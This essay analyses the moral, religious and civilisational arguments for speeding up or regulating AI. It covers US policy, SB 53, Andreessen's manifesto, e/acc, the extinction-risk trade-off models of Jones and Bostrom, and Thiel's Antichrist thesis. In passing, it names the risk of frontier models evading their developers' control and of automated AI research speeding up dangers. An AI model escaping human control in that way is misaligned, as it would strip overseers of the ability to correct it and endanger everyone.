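# Speeding Up or Regulating AI: The Moral, Religious and Civilisational Arguments

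## The dispute over faster or regulated AI, and the kinds of argument used in it

The dispute over faster or regulated AI is about how far public authorities should control the companies that build it. Accelerationists want those companies to move faster, under little or no law specific to AI, because they expect great benefits from the technology or fear that a rival country will get it first. Their opponents want legal duties that a public authority can enforce. Some also want to slow the work or forbid part of it, because they think the most capable systems could cause disasters or escape human control. As of early December 2026, the United States, home to most of the leading companies, has no federal law that settles the dispute. President Donald Trump's administration relies on promises from six companies. Members of Congress have drafted three bills that would let the government block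 a dangerous model, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for the means to slow the work.

Most proposals concern only frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have used the amount of computation instead. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later modifications, and requires a state department to review that definition every year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. President Trump, however, wants "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" as the name for the whole technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

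Preemption is a federal law or order that blocks or overrides US states' AI laws. In principle it determines who makes the rules, not how strict they are, but its opponents fear it would replace strong state laws with weak federal ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders warning against this, signed by both the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

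### The range of positions

| Position | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| No AI-specific rules | Obey the general law, such as fraud and product liability, like any other business |
| Voluntary commitments | Keep promises that no authority can enforce |
| Transparency duties | Publish safety plans and risk assessments, and report serious incidents |
| Mandatory testing with power to block | Submit each frontier model to outside tests, and withhold it if the government refuses release |
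| Pacing | Keep the growth of capabilities within a set rate |
| A pause | Stop some or all frontier development for a time |
| Prohibition | Never build the forbidden kind of system |

Trump's speeches come close to the first position, but news reports differ on a word that affects how close. In November 2026 the president told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out a strict American law, while opposing "globalist" regulation would rule out only an international one. Trump's September speech to the United Nations fits the "globalist" wording better, since it rejected a "globalist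 scheme" but promised that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely. In practice the administration already exercises more control over AI than either wording suggests. One of the three bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalise what the administration now does.

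Its public policy, however, rests on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. Deadlines followed in December, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By the end of that month, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a date breaks no law. The signers of ARI's letter had already objected that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

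California's SB 53 is the clearest American example of transparency duties. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law as an attempt to turn years of corporate promises into something the public can enforce. The company still writes its own plan, and the law gives California no power to stop a release.

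The next position adds that power. Dario Amodei proposed it in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on the model of aircraft safety. Outside evaluators would test the largest models for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three), and the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei heads Anthropic, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Four months later, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, attacked a leaked Anthropic draft for being much weaker than a bill already before Congress.

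Some proposals would regulate the speed of AI development as well as its safety. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They want the ability to slow down, but do not say that anyone should use it yet. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would go further by letting a federal body limit how fast a company's AI capabilities may grow.

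A pause would need much the same tools, because a company that stops has to be able to check that its competitors have stopped too. Unlike a pause, a prohibition has no end date, but it usually has a narrower target. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the ban or on two milder Senate bills.

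Neither party nor faith reliably predicts where someone stands on this range. The Republican senator Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in pressing for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), against the wishes of a Republican president who plays down the need for such checks. In California, the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader frontier-model bill in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the approach of the later SB 53 as "very light-touch". The investor Peter Thiel argues from Christian scripture that AI regulation prepares the way for the Antichrist, while Pope Leo XIV has made a religious case for slowing and governing AI in an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching.

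### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's middle position

All seven positions assume that the dispute is about what developers may do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think this leaves out half the problem. They chart people's views by whether they take seriously AI's potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that stand in the way even when a model is capable, such as regulation, professional habits and slow organisations.

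Kapoor and colleagues call people who take the potential seriously but ignore the bottlenecks "technological determinists". They include many AI chief executives in this group and, more surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics, who also believe that capability decides everything and therefore want to slow its growth. The opposite camp treats existing professions and organisations as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think this camp understands the bottlenecks but defends them even when they are no longer useful, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

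Kapoor and colleagues take both AI's potential and its bottlenecks seriously. In medicine, for example, a determinist predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic answers that the delay comes from clinical trials, which take years, rather than from discovering drugs. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right but should also ask whether drug testing could become faster without becoming careless. On risk, they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put less weight on controlling the models and more on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their view is compatible with several of the seven positions, but it is a reason not to treat any of them as sufficient.

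Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is transformative but "normal", like electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking, which may be right but does not show that the essay is wrong. A more damaging objection concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up progress by building better AI systems. If that happens quickly, capabilities could advance faster than hospitals or courts can reform. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously and have begun to test it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced.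 Such results soon go out of date, and they plan to repeat the test regularly as the models improve.

### Four kinds of argument

People defend these positions with four kinds of argument, and each kind has served both sides.

An argument from consequences judges a policy by its results. Trump argued this way for speed at the United Nations, refusing to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". California's legislators argued this way for regulation. They were concerned that a frontier model might help someone make a biological weapon or evade its developer's control, and they defined a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. In principle, one could weigh such claims against each other, given good enough estimates.

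An argument from rights and consent concerns what people may do to others without permission, whatever the total benefit. On the side of speed, one can object that bans on AI legal advice (an example Kapoor and colleagues use for a different purpose) forbid adults to consult a source they have chosen. On the side of regulation, Matthew Butterick, an author, programmer and lawyer, complains that AI companies put Butterick's own works into their training data without asking. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) recalls learning of this in 2022 and then starting the first lawsuits against the practice; by Butterick's count, there are now 142 such cases in the United States. Because the complaint is about the lack of permission, it would still stand if the models were proven to do more good than harm.

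An argument from religious teaching draws on scripture or the authority of a religious body. Thiel argues for speed this way in his warning about the Antichrist, and the Pope argues for regulation this way in his encyclical. Such an argument has full force only for people who accept the authority it relies on, but religious writers often add reasons that outsiders can share, and a fair reader has to judge those separately.

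People who make a civilisational argument claim that the survival of a way of life or a political order depends on who leads in AI. They usually favour speed, arguing that American rules would give China the lead and that free societies would then live on China's terms. But Christian Ryan, an Anthropic employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, used the same kind of argument for slowing down. In a comment, Ryan described a US-supported pacing effort as "existential" and gave "the liberties of the free world" as one reason.

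### Moral and factual premises

An argument of any kind for or against a rule needs moral premises, about what matters or what people owe one another, and factual premises, about how the world is or what the rule would do. Evidence about how rules work can overturn a factual premise without affecting the moral one, so it helps to know which of the two a disagreement is about.

The case for testing frontier models before release rests on the moral premise that nobody should sell a product that could kill large numbers of people until someone independent has checked it, and on the factual premise that the tests would find the danger. Many opponents of testing accept the moral premise but doubt the factual one, and they can cite Amodei, who supports testing. He reports that under a rigid list of safety requirements, items of very little importance can take up 95 per cent of a company's compliance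 effort while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own voluntary rules.

Even a remark to reporters can contain several premises. In September 2026, a day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether it should slow down or face regulation. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, give the answer: the United States is ahead of China, and Trump wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The president allowed that "we can put guardrails", but said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". Written out in full, and as strongly as the words allow, the argument is this:

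1. The United States leads China in AI. (Factual)
2. The country that wins in AI will have a decisive advantage over all others. (Factual)
3. Slowing down, or adopting more than light guardrails, would cost the United States its lead. (Factual)
4. The dangers that critics describe will not happen, or the winner will be able to handle them. (Factual)
5. American possession of that advantage matters more than whatever the slowdown or the rules would protect. (Moral)
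6. Therefore the United States should not slow down or adopt more than light guardrails.

Trump asserted 1, 2 and 4. The argument also needs 3 and 5, which the listener has to supply. Without 5, for instance, "whoever wins AI wins" gives Beijing as good a reason to hurry as it gives Washington.

Amodei supports premise 2. He compares a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Kapoor and colleagues would doubt the premise, because they expect the pace of organisational change to limit the value of any lead. Premise 3 means something different for each position on the range. Hiring an auditor would hardly end the United States' lead. A long pause by American companies alone might well end it, but a slowdown that China also observed need not, which is why *Pacing the Frontier* calls for an international effort.

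The argument depends most on premise 4. Suppose the United States does lead, the lead is decisive, and any rule would endanger it. If the winning company then loses control of what it has built, no country gains the advantage described in premise 2, and the reason for hurrying is gone.

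## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the claim that delay costs lives

Trump's argument for speed needs a rival country. Marc Andreessen's would apply even if China had no AI companies at all, because it rests on the people whom AI could save. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. In October 2023 he published the best-known moral case for speed. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argues roughly as follows:

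1. Everything good depends on economic growth. (Factual)
2. Growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are shrinking and resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going. (Factual)
3. AI is a "universal problem solver", and can prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. (Factual)
4. Slowing AI therefore lets people die whom it would have saved. (Factual)
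5. Letting people die in this way is as bad as killing them. (Moral)
6. Therefore slowing AI is "a form of murder".

The claims about growth explain why Andreessen cares so much about technology, but the charge of murder doesn't depend on them. It depends on the claim that AI will save lives, the moral premise about letting die, and a further premise, which he doesn't defend, that faster AI will not kill more people than it saves. He supports his optimism with a list of old problems and the inventions that dealt with them, such as the Green Revolution for starvation and vaccines for pandemics. The pattern is real, but people were able to improve those inventions because they survived the early failures, which would be impossible after human extinction.

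The moral premise is also stronger than most people would accept. People don't usually consider a regulator a murderer for holding back a drug for a year of tests, even if the drug turns out to work. If Andreessen counts statistical deaths as killings, he also has to count the deaths that AI might cause. By that standard, someone who raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point kills 82 million people on average, more than die in a year from all causes.

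### A creed with enemies and patron saints

The words "we believe" occur more than a hundred times in the manifesto. Andreessen says he is "here to bring the good news", invites readers to join, and ends with a list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" in place of notes and citations. The saints include Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace, Friedrich Nietzsche, the Futurist poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti and the fictional John Galt. This religious form is odd, because Andreessen thinks the best moral defence of markets is that they occupy people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions".

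Andreessen also names enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. They include stagnation (a fear he shares with Peter Thiel), central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, regulatory capture and the "know-it-all" expert. He describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has run for sixty years under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Most arguments for binding oversight fall under one of those names. In his account, anyone who makes them has caught a "zombie" idea and needs help to escape, but this diagnosis does not answer the arguments themselves.

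One of the manifesto's enemies is the precautionary principle, which holds that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. Andreessen blames it for stopping the spread of nuclear power, which he calls perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He gives no figures, but excessive caution does have victims, and they are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. This is a good reason to weigh the harm that delay causes, though delay may still turn out to be the better choice.

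Andreessen denies that his philosophy is political or utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed the day after the manifesto appeared, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is plainly right at least about the politics, since Andreessen takes sides on universal basic income, economic planning and American military strength.

### Effective accelerationism and the "will of the universe"

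Two of the manifesto's patron saints are pseudonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. They belong to founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind @BasedBeffJezos, announced the movement in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic article in The New Atlantis that calls e/acc an overdue corrective to gloom in Silicon Valley.

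*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) begins with thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England has studied "dissipative adaptation", in which matter driven by an outside source of energy rearranges itself in ways that absorb and use up more of it. Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe favours life, then intelligence, then larger organisms such as companies and states. They also regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. They want to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

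*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics but rejects e/acc's use of it. England's equation compares how likely a system is to end up in one state or another. Only one of its four terms favours states that use up more energy on average, and the others can outweigh it. Bare soil turns sunlight into heat about as well as a tree does, so the equation gives the tree no special advantage. Mercury receives roughly as much total solar energy as the Earth but has no life. The theory also requires energy from outside the system, and as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole has no such supply.

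Even if the physics were right, "the universe tends to produce more intelligence" is a description, and "we ought to speed up AI" is an instruction. To connect them, e/acc needs a moral premise, presumably that people ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards. This is very hard to believe. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The LessWrong essay uses gravity to illustrate a further problem. Someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to fall. If the tendency towards intelligence is that strong, it doesn't need a movement to promote it, and if people can resist it, they still need a reason not to.

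An accelerationist could drop the appeal to the will of the universe and argue only that a universe with more intelligence is better. That moral view is coherent, but thermodynamics doesn't support it, and it conflicts with Andreessen's. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, so a future in which machines replaced humanity and spread to the stars could count as a success. For anyone who wants speed because AI will save human lives, that future would be the worst possible failure. Andreessen insists that the machines "work for us" but does not mention this difference.

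The *Notes* contain a better argument that needs no cosmic premise. Regulators work with simple models of a complicated society, and their information is late and incomplete. Markets try many things at once and keep what works, so a rule that forces everyone to do the same thing removes the variety a society learns from. Andreessen makes the same point, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek. The argument is strong against detailed central control of how people use AI, but much weaker where a single trial could kill everyone, since nobody would be left to learn from it.

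### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, and 30 million is about 0.37 per cent of that number. A one-year delay would therefore prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.37 percentage points, for instance from 5 per cent to 4.63 per cent. A five-year delay would have to lower it by about 1.8 points.

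The calculation assumes that:

- AI will be able to prevent half of all deaths (an illustrative figure, not an estimate);
- the benefit reaches everyone in the world as soon as the AI exists;
- a year's delay in AI means a full year's delay in the benefit;
- every death counts equally, whatever the person's age;
- people who are not yet born count for nothing.

Changing the preventable share changes the result in proportion:

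| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Cut in extinction risk that repays a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 million | 0.04 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| 25% | 15 million | 0.18 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 points |

Even if AI could abolish death altogether, then, cutting extinction risk by less than one percentage point would be enough to offset the lives lost to a year's delay. A given delay might not reduce the risk by that much, and a year in which companies stop development and nobody does any safety work might not reduce it at all.

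Counting years of life instead of lives usually favours delay, because most people who die are old. If the people AI saved lived another ten years on average, while the average living person has about 40 years left, the break-even point would fall to 0.09 points. If AI cured ageing, however, each person saved would gain centuries, about as many as each person killed in an extinction would lose, and the break-even point would return to about 0.37 points.

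Future generations make a far larger difference. Counting just ten future people for each person now alive lowers the break-even point to 0.03 points. Twenty years before the manifesto, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to space settlement in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and found that every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that preventing extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. By his estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

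Andreessen can't easily disregard future people, because he wants a population of 50 billion or more and descendants who "live in the stars", and he writes that "we owe the past, and the future". Bostrom's comparison is therefore the right one for his values. The case for speed is stronger on a person-affecting view, which holds that the interests of existing people matter and that nobody is harmed merely because possible people never come to exist. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrived.

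### Jones's and Bostrom's models

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year it runs. He admits that the risk figures are "completely made up" and focuses on how the answer changes with the assumptions.

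In this first model, society should keep running the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is 10. For Americans today the ratio is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, so the ratio rises towards 10. How quickly it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its appeal.

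If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years. This makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If γ is 2, there is a limit to how much well-being consumption can provide, and society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk doubles to 2 per cent, society should never start the AI, whichever value of γ is right.

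Jones's second model has a single decision, with all the risk taken at once, and it allows AI to lengthen life as well as raise consumption. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Economists mostly prefer values of γ above 1, and at those values money justifies hardly any risk. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would justify only about a 7 per cent risk of extinction. Medicine justifies much more risk because the extra years of life are, in Jones's words, "in the same units" as the years lost to extinction. This supports Andreessen's argument from lives saved but weakens his argument from abundance.

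In this model, putting more weight on the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings no medical gains, in line with *Astronomical Waste*. If AI halves the death rate, the same change pushes the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. Jones's result differs from Bostrom's because Jones's society must adopt the AI now or never, whereas Bostrom's could wait, make it safer and still enjoy nearly all the benefits. Jones concedes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow for delay, and reported in August 2025 that corrected code showed a pause to be best in some cases where the original code had not. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, and notes that many would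 disagree.

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper written from the person-affecting view. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Waiting is dangerous too, because 170,000 people die each day. If the average person has 40 years left, and superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Building it would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

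The 97 per cent figure is easy to misuse. It compares launching immediately with never launching, and so bears only on a permanent prohibition. For a choice between launching now and launching later, Bostrom has a different formula. Waiting pays if

p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where p is the present chance that a launch would kill everyone, m₀ is the annual death rate before launch, m₁ is the death rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Take a launch that would be 50 per cent likely to kill everyone today. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the formula recommends launching at once, since waiting gains so little. At 10 per cent a year it recommends waiting about nine years, and at 50 per cent a year about four.

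One of the inputs exaggerates the cost of short delays. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or about 0.75 per cent. With safety work cutting the risk by 10 per cent a year, his rate makes it worth starting to wait only if the present risk is above 19 per cent. The real rate lowers that to about 6 per cent. (The people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so his figure is less misleading for long delays.)

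Bostrom advises moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before full release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He recommends the pause at that point because researchers would learn most about safety once they had the actual system to study. He also finds that safety tests improve the expected outcome, provided those in charge will act on the results. This is close to mandatory testing with a power to block release, which Andreessen, going by his manifesto, would class as the enemy.

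He is more worried about pauses that come too early or work badly. They could drive development into military programmes or less scrupulous countries, let computing power build up for a sudden leap later, or become permanent bans. He says *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* implies no particular policy, and in the online discussion of the paper he wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, all things considered.

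### Who takes the risk, who gains, and whether rules delay cures

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, writes about his chances of reaching 65 before an AI catastrophe kills him.

One objection to the comparison with surgery concerns consent. A heart patient risks one life and can refuse the operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would risk the lives of everyone, including people who had said no. Bostrom replies that delay also imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and cannot wait, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move faster. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks waiting is neutral, and those groups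 do deserve a say. But it shows that people's interests conflict, which is normally a reason for a public decision, and it does not support leaving the choice to the developers. Indeed, Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, points to the profit motive, observing that the belief in an AI that solves all human problems makes fast development "a moral imperative, not to mention the investment opportunity of a lifetime". An investor's interest doesn't make an argument false, and Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of its value, while the rest goes to society. But the same reasoning applies to harms.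 A company whose product killed millions of people would bear only a small share of the loss, so companies will take more risk than the public would choose. Nordhaus's figure therefore supports both encouraging innovation and regulating its dangers.

The most practical objection is that rules on frontier models may not delay cures at all. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish safety plans, which seems unlikely to delay a cancer drug. Kapoor and colleagues' point about clinical trials applies here too, and Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of general human ability would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass trials and then reach the whole world. If a year's delay in AI delayed cures by only one month, it would lead to 2.5 million deaths instead of 30 million, and the break-even point would fall to 0.03 points.

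An accelerationist can reply that trials come after discovery, so a drug discovered a year late will reach patients a year late, however long the trials take. Both sides are right in some cases. A late discovery does little harm when other promising drugs are already waiting for trials, but when a disease has no promising drug, patients lose a year for each year of delay in finding one. The effect of delay also depends on which kinds of AI are slowed. A rule that covers only the largest general models would not affect a hospital's diagnostic software, while a long pause on all advanced AI might. Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" does not distinguish between these cases.

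### The argument since the manifesto

Andreessen has not withdrawn any of the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation about the essay, and presented it as a challenge to the prevailing pessimism about technology. But his political case has become more national and more commercial. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the main threat to technology start-ups and ranked American technological supremacy equal to any other political issue. The firm has since helped fund election campaigns against state AI laws.

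The promise of a technology that solves everything has reached ordinary investors. Maréchal reports that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, relied heavily on the prospect of superintelligence when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. She objects that politicians and journalists now treat AI's transformative power as settled while ignoring the stranger beliefs behind it. Her objection about AI's power is weaker now that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics over the past year. But the moral case for speed depends on AI curing ageing and doing so safely, and the mathematical results are not evidence of either.

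In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump, partly because they disliked the Biden administration's AI policy. By June 2026 the Trump administration was itself restricting frontier models. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) concluded that the two investors had wanted access to power all along, and noted that they had complained bitterly that President Biden would not meet them. It also pointed out that Andreessen, who champions "little tech", has sat on Meta's board for years. Their motives are hard to establish from outside. But if any deceleration of AI is a form of murder, that charge also applies to Trump, whom they endorsed.

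## Peter Thiel's argument that AI regulation prepares the way for the Antichrist

Andreessen argues for speed because AI could save lives. Peter Thiel also worries about stagnation, but he is more afraid of the world government that might be set up to control AI. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who opposes Christ and wins power before the end of the world. Thiel thinks such a ruler would rise today by promising to protect people from dangerous technology, and that campaigners for global AI rules are helping to prepare the way for one.

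Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, was the first outside investor in Facebook, and financed JD Vance's campaign for the Senate. He is a Protestant who calls himself a "small-o orthodox Christian" and a "humble classical liberal", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025).

Thiel had already lectured privately on the Antichrist at Oxford and Harvard, as The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* notes. In October 2024 he explained his views in two filmed conversations with Peter Robinson, the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* and *Part II*. His views became national news a year later. From 15 September to 6 October 2025, he gave four lectures of about two hours each at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. The lectures were off the record, according to the event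 listing, but recordings leaked, and on 10 October The Washington Post reported on them in *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025).

Thiel then published his ideas with a co-author, Sam Wolfe. Their first essay, *Voyages to the End of the World*, appeared in the November 2025 issue of First Things, a conservative religious journal. In March 2026 Thiel lectured for four days in Rome, a few blocks from the Vatican. Bove (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, reported that some Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous". The Catholic universities first associated with the event denied any official part in it. First Things published Thiel and Wolfe's second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, on 13 July 2026, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

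### The argument step by step

Put together from the interviews, lectures and essays, the argument runs:

1. Since 1945, people have had technology that could destroy the world: first nuclear weapons, and now perhaps engineered viruses and AI.
2. People who are frightened enough will give power to anyone who promises them "peace and safety".
3. Only a world government with very effective policing could stop everyone from building a dangerous technology.
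4. A world government would become a tyranny that nobody could escape or reverse, which is the kind of rule that prophecy assigns to the Antichrist.
5. People who call for global controls on AI spread the fear and design the institutions, so they serve the Antichrist without meaning to.
6. Therefore people should resist those controls and look for another way to survive.

Thiel takes step 3 from his opponents. Robinson read him a passage in which Nick Bostrom says that such dangers require "effective global governance", and Thiel added that stopping people from programming AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". In San Francisco he named Bostrom as one of the "legionnaires of the Antichrist", along with the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. Bostrom is an odd choice because, according to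 Häggström, Bostrom's latest paper argues for accelerationism.

The clearest illustration comes from *Watchmen*, a 1980s comic that Thiel and Wolfe discuss in their first essay. A billionaire called Ozymandias fakes an alien invasion that kills millions of people in New York, and the terrified Americans and Soviets form a world government. Thiel and Wolfe call him "a type of Antichrist". Unlike the alien invasion, however, the dangers of AI are real in Thiel's view. He told Robinson that the effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can, many of whom work on AI safety) were winning Silicon Valley's debate about AI. He objects that their remedy is worse than the dangers it is meant to prevent, so his argument depends mostly on step 4.

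### Scripture, Solovyov and the restrainer

In 1 Thessalonians 5:3, Paul warns that sudden destruction will come upon people while they are saying "peace and safety". Thiel calls the phrase the Antichrist's slogan, but the verse does not mention the Antichrist. The verse is usually read to mean that Christ's return will surprise people who feel secure, according to *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that explains Thiel's views without endorsing them. A study Bible links the verse to the false prophets in Jeremiah, who assured everyone that invasion was far away. On that reading, Yudkowsky is hardly a false prophet, and the warning better fits people who say the dangers of AI "won't happen", as Trump did.

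Thiel takes his portrait of the Antichrist from a story the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published in 1900. Solovyov's Antichrist is a brilliant humanitarian who writes a bestseller called *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*. Solovyov writes that he believed in God but "preferred himself". Thiel sees a "plot hole" in the story, because the Antichrist takes over the world merely by giving hypnotic speeches. Readers in 1900 could not imagine weapons that might end civilisation. Now that people can, Thiel says, the Antichrist could win power by constantly talking about Armageddon. This makes the story more believable, but it is not evidence that the events will happen.

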